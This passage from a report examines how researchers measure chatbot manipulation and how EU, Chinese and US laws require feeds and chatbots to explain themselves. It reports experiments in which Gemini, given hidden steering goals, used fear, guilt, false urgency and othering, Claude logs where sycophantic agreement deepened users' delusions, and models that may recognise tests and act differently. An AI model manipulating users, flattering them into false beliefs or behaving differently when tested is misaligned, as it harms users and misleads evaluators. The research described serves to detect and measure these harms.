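- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment ($3 in the US) to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest an extra $1 bonus.
- In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer known risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

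The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards.

The table shows the share of people who did each thing, calculated from the published counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or chatbot promoted.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
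|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

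Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched sides under explicit steering and 175 didn't, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

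The largest effect (odds ratio 4.76) was in the finance experiments, among people who already leaned towards the model's position. Under explicit steering, 49% of them moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement, compared with 17% of those who read the cards.

Effects on behaviour were weaker. Both chatbots got more people to sign the petition and to invest the bonus, but the differences in donations and paid trials were small enough to be due to chance. The investment result is hard to interpret because it apparently counts everyone who invested the bonus in their final choice of funds, including people who had rejected the chatbot's advice. Those people may have invested because discussing the choice made them more confident.

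### How much of the effect was manipulation

The comparison with the cards can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Unlike the cards, a chatbot can answer questions and explain things. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the finance chatbots may have done so well because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. The comparison also depends on how persuasive the cards are. In the health experiments, the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and changed unusually many minds, which made the chatbots look less effective. None of the participants talked to a chatbot whose only instruction was to help them decide, or to one that argued openly for one side. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

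Comparing the two kinds of steering comes closer to isolating manipulation, since people in both groups talked to the same model. The researchers had a judge check Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging another group. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

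At a rate of 8.8% per reply, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one manipulative technique if each reply were independent. The true share is probably lower, because some conversations will contain several manipulative replies. A secret goal was enough to produce some manipulation without any instruction to manipulate.

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, but the two chatbots didn't differ significantly in how many beliefs or actions they changed. High propensity therefore did not reliably mean high efficacy. In the other two subjects, explicit steering changed some beliefs more often, most clearly in health, where 55% switched sides compared with 41%. But the researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they don't know how much more often the model used them in the health conversations.

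Individual techniques also had mixed results. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it used othering or tried to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

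The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. It matched the experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched other human annotators' labels only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues argue that experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople. But the experts and the judge scored only 0.15 on their agreement scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both people and software seem unable to apply these definitions consistently to borderline replies. False alarms on ordinary replies look less worrying, since the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was simply asked to help someone decide.

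Participants often failed to notice that the chatbot was biased. In the policy experiments, they were asked whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective, and rated it an average of 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering. In the finance experiments, they rated it about 3.8 on whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision. Participants rated the health chatbots much lower on both questions.

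Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to take the actions on offer, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A company that tests a model only on Americans may therefore misjudge what it will do elsewhere.

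Google DeepMind chose the model, the techniques and the instructions for the judge. The results aren't favorable to Gemini, which is somewhat reassuring, and the company has published its testing materials so that others can repeat the experiments. But the experiments tested only one model, so they can't show whether Gemini is better or worse than its competitors.

### Predicting changes of belief from a transcript

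Experiments with people would be less necessary if software could estimate from a conversation how much it had changed someone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful goal, such as making the user more dependent on it, and in others it had a hidden beneficial goal or none. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down.

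The researchers first scored the transcripts using instructions from several existing manipulation detectors. The scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation of 0.14 meant it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

This is a somewhat unfair test of the detectors, because good advice also changes minds, and the researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction. But people whose chatbot had a harmful goal were about twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief. Still, a developer couldn't assume that a conversation without obvious manipulation had left the user's beliefs unchanged. The result also differs sharply from what Yue and colleagues found with a simulated user, whose resistance fell as the manipulation score rose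 (a correlation of −0.89).

The researchers then gave each transcript and the person's first rating to four language models and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the detectors' results. Adding the person's age, personality scores and other details didn't consistently improve the predictions.

In practical terms, the predictions were poor. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 15.7 points, because that is how far beliefs moved on average. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 16.6 points, worse than predicting no change. These models can help pick out conversations in which someone's beliefs probably moved a lot, but they can't replace asking the person.

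Neither this study nor Google DeepMind's checked whether the changes lasted. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) followed 120 participants and reported that some effects remained after a week, especially when the chatbot had appealed to authority. Its evidence is weak, though, because it gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what seems to be the same relation between how manipulative a reply was and how strongly people reacted.

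### Analysing real conversations

A company can avoid artificial settings by studying conversations its users have had. These may reveal people's medical problems, quarrels and secrets, so the company needs a way to study the conversations without having its staff read them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, led the study. The researchers used a tool called Clio, which works in stages:

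1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removes conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user has malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk.
3. The larger model also writes a short description of how the user and the chatbot behaved.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group, with illustrative phrases in place of exact quotations.

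The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", which is broader than manipulation. It covers conversations that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values, even if the chatbot didn't push her in any direction. For example, one group of users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them with little or no change. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

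About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, because the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. The two other kinds of severe risk were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

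Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000, or 0.076%, with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Such estimates are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers compared the judge's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of severity, but this measure would count a "severe" rating as a success even if a human had rated the conversation "moderate". The first stage also misses a little over 10% of the conversations that should go on to the second.

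The logs contain some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some described cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of it. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back to tell it. But there is no comparison group, so some users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude.

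In the logs, distorted beliefs came mostly from sycophantic agreement and seldom from outright invention. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built something more elaborate on the answer. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Conversations where people asked for moral verdicts or scripts were usually more stable.

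In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks got more thumbs-up ratings than average. These ratings from real users support the concern that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the models may have changed, and so may the people who leave ratings.

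Only Anthropic can repeat this analysis on Claude's logs, but it has published the instructions for the ratings, so other companies could apply them to their own logs. Clio's privacy protections also limit what Anthropic's researchers can learn. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over the months it might take to become dependent on a chatbot.

### Looking inside the model

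All of these methods examine what a chatbot writes or what people do afterwards. Interpretability research examines the calculations in between. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can collect the activations for many sycophantic replies and many honest replies to the same questions, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

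v = average activation for sycophantic replies − average activation for honest replies

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new reply with activation a, the dot product a·v gives a score, and a high score suggests that the model is in a state like the one that accompanies sycophancy. A developer could score every reply this way with little computation and without running a second model to evaluate it.

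The direction v may capture something other than sycophancy. If the sycophantic examples are also warmer in tone, a kind but honest reply may get a high score. One check is to try v on new examples in which warmth and honesty vary separately. A stronger check is to add a multiple of v to the activations, or subtract it, while the model writes. If this makes the replies more or less sycophantic, v at least affects the behaviour rather than only being correlated with it.

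Researchers have made this second check work for sycophancy in fairly small open models, but detecting manipulation in a commercial chatbot is much harder. A direction that works on short factual questions may fail in a long conversation about someone's marriage, and manipulation includes techniques as different as flattery and false urgency, which may not share a single direction. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), cited in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to follow persuasion over several turns, which is closer to a realistic conversation.

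Interpretability could be most useful when a transcript looks innocent, such as when a chatbot mentions only the facts that support what the user already believes. It could also provide evidence about intent, which transcripts rarely do. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. Even a perfect understanding of the model would not show how the chatbot affected the user.

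### What developers publish with a new model

Developers usually release a model card or system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Google included early results from its manipulation experiments in the card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a separate safety report. The card gave readers some information about whether Gemini could change people's minds, but not about how often it used manipulative techniques. According to Akbulut and colleagues, those figures were first published later, in their paper, with detailed results by subject and country.

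Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to refer to manipulation, or related ideas such as persuasion, in their model cards or published rules. Companies have no agreed standard for measuring or reporting manipulation. Two companies could both report a "manipulation rate" of 5% even if one counted replies under hostile instructions and the other counted whole conversations in ordinary use.

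### Why tests can miss the problem

Serious cases are rare, so a test may not contain any. If a fraction p of conversations goes wrong, the chance of finding at least one case in n randomly chosen conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sharma and colleagues found severe belief distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a sample of 660 conversations, the size of DarkBench, would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one case. For a 95% chance, a tester would need nearly 4,000. Testers therefore have a good reason to write prompts that provoke bad behaviour, even though the resulting rates don't describe ordinary use.

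A test that reports only averages can miss rare cases of manipulation even if it includes them. Standard tests also missed manipulation that targeted 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Google DeepMind's experiments are large enough to find modest effects on the average participant, but its researchers leave for future work the study of personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. A developer could oversample such people in its tests, but experimenting on them would raise serious ethical problems. The developer would also have to guess in advance what makes someone vulnerable.

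Most tests are also short. DarkBench scores a single reply, Yue and colleagues used four rounds of conversation, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* used at most ten turns. In the Claude logs, the conversations that validated users' beliefs about persecution often ran to 30, 50 or more exchanges. A short test could miss a chatbot that gently corrects such a belief at first but stops by the thirtieth message.

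Simulated users make it practical to test chatbots over long conversations, but they can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the share of chatbot replies containing manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The researchers think the simulated participants interacted with the chatbot differently from real ones. This simulation exaggerated the problem, but simulated users who are too sensible could hide it.

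Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. This can happen if the test's prompts end up in its training data. Anyone can download DarkBench, and Kran and colleagues suggest that developers use it to train dark patterns out of their models. That might well improve the models, but it would make their DarkBench scores unreliable, since a model can learn the right replies to 660 prompts without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A model may also recognise an unfamiliar test because the situation is too neat or the user too obviously gullible. Testers can make this less likely by basing their prompts on real conversations and keeping them private. Logs of ordinary conversations largely avoid the problem, but a company can study them only after the model has talked to users.

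## What providers of recommender systems are required to explain

Most of what outsiders know about how feeds work comes from code that companies chose to publish, leaks, or experiments that researchers ran without the companies' help. Laws can force companies to reveal more. One of the most detailed, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), entitles users, auditors, researchers and regulators to different information.

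The heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The lighter duties apply to all online platforms except those run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Users | An interface that doesn't deceive or manipulate them |
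| 27 | Online platforms | Users | The main parameters of the recommender and the reasons for their relative importance |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Users | At least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 34, 35 | Very large platforms | Regulators | A yearly assessment of the risks their service creates, and measures to reduce them |
| 37 | Very large platforms | Independent auditors | Access to data and premises for a yearly audit |
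| 40 | Very large platforms | Regulators and approved researchers | Data, and for regulators an explanation of the algorithms |
| 42 | Very large platforms | The public | The risk assessment, the measures taken and the audit report |

### What Article 27 asks for

A platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language, and explain why it suggests certain content. The law firm Freshfields notes that this duty doesn't cover every parameter or apply to search engines. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the feed.

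The article requires providers to give reasons for the parameters' relative importance, but not numbers. Suppose X had told its users only that a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like. That statement would have stayed true when X cut the weight on replies in August 2026, even though the cut reversed the order of the two posts in the first section's example.

Article 27 doesn't mention the objective function or the optimisation horizon either. A list of criteria such as "accounts you follow" and "videos you watched" seems to satisfy the wording, though one could argue that explaining why a video appears requires saying what the system maximises.

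TikTok's help page *How TikTok recommends content*, in the version it had published by 2025, shows what this looks like in practice. It sorts the parameters into three groups:

- user interactions, such as likes, shares, comments, and whether someone watched a video to the end or skipped it
- information about the content, such as sounds, hashtags and the number of views
- information about the user, such as language, location and type of device

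TikTok adds that interactions, which can include viewing time, generally carry more weight than the other two groups, so users get a rough order of importance but not the weights themselves. TikTok describes the aim as finding content that is likely to interest the user. This is a purpose rather than an objective function, because the page doesn't include how TikTok measures interest. Users also can't tell from the page whether the system counts only their next response or also how much they will watch next week.

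The grouping also hides the difference between watching a video and tapping "not interested", since both are interactions. The European Commission later considered that difference important. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's preliminary view is that the feed gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something. A user who has read that interactions matter most still can't tell what will happen if she taps the button but keeps watching.

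### A feed without profiling

Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her interests. Under Article 38, a very large platform must offer a version of each of its recommenders that works without profiling, such as a feed of videos that are popular in the user's country. This version doesn't have to be the default, and it can still favour content that provokes people, since that doesn't require personal data.

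A platform can also make the alternative tedious to use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a feed without profiling back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court called this a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to preserve users' choices. The ruling came in fast-track proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

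### Risk assessments that users can read

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. Platforms have to consider how the design of their recommenders affects these risks. The only manipulation the article mentions is manipulation *of* the service, for example through fake accounts. The article therefore covers a feed that manipulates its users only through the feed's effects, such as damage to their mental health.

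Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. Each year the platform pays an independent auditor to give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the assessment, the measures and the audit report within three months of receiving that report. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but the regulators get the full versions.

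*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) checks TikTok's published assessment for 2025 against these articles. TikTok acknowledges the problem, which it calls "Concentrated Content". It accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules.

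The assessment is much vaguer about how large the risk is. TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. The overall rating could have fallen in the same way if the safeguards had reduced time spent on the app but left repetition unchanged.

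TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models", meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't reveal how much repetition these models allow. It supports its claim that the remaining risk is only medium with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on subjects such as suicide and self-harm. But the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules. As Isola points out, you can't tell from the number of removals whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people use its various controls, but not how much the controls change what those people see.

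A better and fairly simple measure would be how often TikTok users get five or more videos on a sensitive theme within, say, fifty recommendations, with and without the dispersion models. Article 34 doesn't prescribe a measure, so each platform can choose how to describe its own risks.

### What regulators and researchers can demand

Article 40 goes much further than Article 27, but mostly for the benefit of regulators. A very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if the Commission or the regulator in the country where it is based asks. This is broad enough to cover the objective function, the exact weights and the horizon. "Testing" presumably includes the A/B tests that can reward a feed for changing its users even if its training doesn't.

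The Commission has other powers to obtain documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and to keep records of future changes. For its February 2026 findings on TikTok's design, the Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies to repeated requests for information, as well as interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. Users don't normally see this material unless the Commission describes it in a decision.

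Researchers can apply for private data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and want to study systemic risks or the measures against them. A national regulator decides whether to approve the researchers, who must publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, for instance because it would expose trade secrets. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for data that is publicly accessible on the platform.

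A comment in Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that this access would help people understand the risks of recommenders and add scrutiny beyond risk assessments and audits. That seems right, especially for logs of the kind Carroll and colleagues needed to forecast preference shifts. But Article 40 entitles researchers only to data. They can't make the platform retrain its recommender or assign users to a different feed, so they would still depend on whatever tests the company chose to run.

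### Why the ban on dark patterns covers less than it seems to

Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, its second paragraph excludes any practice already covered by the EU's data protection law or its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. For example, data protection law covers a cookie banner that hides the "reject" button, and the directive covers a shop's false countdown to the end of a sale.

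The remaining practices include those where users aren't buying anything or handing over data. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* describes one such case, in which people needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content on Facebook or Instagram, and some of the prompts urged them to consult a lawyer first. Meta has promised to make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks and to remove emotionally manipulative language from the process.

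It is less clear whether Article 25 covers endless scroll. The Commission has long held that continuing to use a free service can be a commercial decision, so a feature that keeps people scrolling could fall under the 2005 directive and therefore outside Article 25. It is also debatable whether choosing the next video counts as designing an "interface". These doubts may help explain why the Commission based its cases about addictive design mainly on the duties to assess and reduce risks.

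### The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to an explanation, which applies to companies of any size. Article 15 lets a person ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about her. If the company makes certain automated decisions about her, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

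The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. Showing to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

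For a feed, such an explanation might read, "If you had skipped the last three videos about dieting, the next one would have been about cooking." Most users could understand that more easily than a table of weights.

But this right probably doesn't cover most feed rankings. It applies to decisions under Article 22, which must be based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a phone contract can meet that standard, but seeing one video instead of another usually won't. The GDPR requires an explanation "at least in those cases", which could support a broader duty, though only weakly.

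The argument is stronger in cases of serious harm. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commission believes that repeated exposure on TikTok can worsen existing eating disorders, which is surely a significant effect. But the harm comes from a long series of recommendations, while Article 22 refers to a decision. A court could, however, treat the system's lasting classification of a user, such as "interested in weight loss", as the decision. The Court took a somewhat similar approach in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, holding that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. It is unclear whether the Court would extend that reasoning to feeds. In the meantime, users can request their own data, including the interests a platform has inferred about them.

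### Findings and decisions so far

When the Commission suspects a breach of the Digital Services Act, it can publish preliminary findings, which are roughly equivalent to charges. The company can inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission may then decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or it can accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding.

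By early December 2026, the Commission had taken these steps in cases about feeds, design and related matters:

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rewards for watching videos in the TikTok Lite app | Binding commitments, August 2024 |
| X | Misleading "verified" ticks, records of adverts, researchers' access to public data | Decision and fine, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Transparency of adverts | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
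| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting of illegal content, and appeals | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam adverts | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |

The €120 million fine against X (about £104 million, according to Computer Weekly) was the first under the Act. The decision relied partly on Article 25, because anyone could buy the tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity, but it did not concern how X ranks posts.

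The nearest thing to a completed case about addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points they could exchange for vouchers when they completed tasks such as watching videos. After the Commission opened proceedings, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU permanently. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive.

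The main cases against TikTok and Meta are still undecided. In each, the Commission accuses the company of failing to assess the risks properly and failing to reduce them. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that, in the Commission's view, Meta ignored available information about how long minors spend on its apps at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to excessive use. Teenagers get time-management tools by default but can easily dismiss them, and the Commission made similar criticisms of TikTok's tools.

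A charge of poor assessment is easier to prove than a charge of manipulation. The Commission can compare the company's published assessment with its internal data and show that the company left something out. It doesn't have to show that the feed learned to exploit people, or even that any particular user was harmed, so the duty to explain may let it bring a case that it couldn't build from the feed's effects alone.

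The Commission wants changes to both the interface and the recommender. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, provide effective breaks, and focus its recommendations less on engagement. In the November case, it suggested that TikTok rely more on what users say they want, make the controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as a signal.

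Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, since that signal alone can personalise a TikTok feed. Viewing time is a poor measure of interest, but likes and shares are imperfect measures too, and without viewing time the feed would be worse at finding things for people who never press any buttons.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Meta also disputes the allegations against it. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* estimates that the maximum fine for Meta would exceed €12 billion. The much simpler case about reporting tools took 13 months to go from preliminary findings to binding commitments.

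In July 2025, the Commission also issued guidelines on Article 28, which requires platforms to give children a high level of privacy, safety and security. The recommended measures include turning off autoplay (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

### The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. Companies have no duties under it yet, because the European Parliament and the member states have not taken positions on it. It would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

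Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would close the gap in Article 25 because the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. An annex would list deceptive designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to that part of the list without a new law. The Commission could also investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover.

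Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal's definition of a commercial decision expressly includes continuing to use a service. A feed designed to manipulate someone into watching for another hour could therefore be illegal even if she never spends any money. The proposal's definition of vulnerability also covers a person's circumstances, not only her age or a disability. That fits the evidence on feeds and chatbots better than fixed categories do, since someone going through a divorce may be easy to exploit for a few months.

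The proposal would require a way to switch off addictive features such as endless scroll. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports strong objections from members of the European Parliament. Kathleen Van Brempt argued that hiding a switch in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, when the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants such features and personalised recommendations to be off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

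The objection is persuasive if users have two decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, because the deliberate self would have to find the switch when the impulsive self wasn't in charge. But some people in the Netflix experiment valued the convenience of autoplay, and an opt-out would let them keep it without doing anything.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms, and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main workings in a suitable way. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act doesn't explicitly require a platform to state its recommender's purpose, but the difference may be small in practice, because a company could meet China's requirement to state the purpose with a phrase like "to help users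 find content they enjoy".

The Chinese rules also forbid companies to build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must offer either a feed that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and they must let users select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the company must explain it. This requirement might cover cases that the GDPR's test of a single significant decision would exclude, though the rules don't define "major influence".

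Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and submit a self-assessment. The public gets only a short description of each algorithm.

The same rules also help the state control what people see. They require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", and the regulator that receives the explanations is also responsible for censorship. A duty to explain an algorithm to the authorities can therefore help a government influence users, even while making it harder for a company to do so. Fines are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is tiny by European standards, but officials can also suspend a service from posting new content, which would be a much greater threat to a large platform.

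### American laws on addictive feeds

Several US states have tried to restrict feeds for children instead of requiring explanations. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025.

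The laws define an addictive feed, with some exceptions, as one that selects or ranks other users' content using information about the user or the user's device. This definition does not depend on the feed's objective. A feed trained to show children only what they would be glad, a year later, to have watched would count as addictive if it used their viewing history, while a feed that showed every child the same stream of outrage would not. Lawmakers may have chosen this definition because it is easier to check than one based on the objective, which would require access to the system.

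The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed by its own content standards. But the Court expressly left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law on these grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to block the rules on addictive feeds as a whole. It reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts about that algorithm, so companies may have to argue their cases individually. It did block a separate requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. According to *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (Holt, 2026),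 Google, Meta and TikTok were suing California in November 2026 over a law on addictive features for under-16s.

A company that claims protection under this argument has an interest in showing that its feed reflects editorial judgement about what people ought to see. Describing the feed as a neutral prediction of what each user will click on weakens that claim. Litigation could therefore reveal information about objectives and weights that no American law requires the company to publish.

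The First Amendment also limits when the government can force companies to speak, which leaves rules that require explanations open to challenge. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on the part of another California law that would have made companies report how their services might harm children and how they planned to reduce the risk. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. An American version of Article 34 might fail for the same reason.

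States have had more success with lawsuits over harm. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case brought by most US states. They had accused it of deliberately designing features that hooked children on Instagram and Facebook, and of hiding its own research on the harm. The settlement leaves those claims unproven. The amount is more than a hundred times the only fine the Commission had by then imposed under the Digital Services Act.

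## What developers of chatbots are required to explain

Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act mainly for services that carry other people's posts. The main European law on chatbots is the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 5 bans some manipulative systems but doesn't require anyone to explain how a system works. Several later articles address manipulation by requiring explanations, but a chatbot can still be illegal under Article 5 even if its developer has supplied them all.

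### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025 and contains two bans on manipulation. A system is illegal if it meets every condition in either column.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
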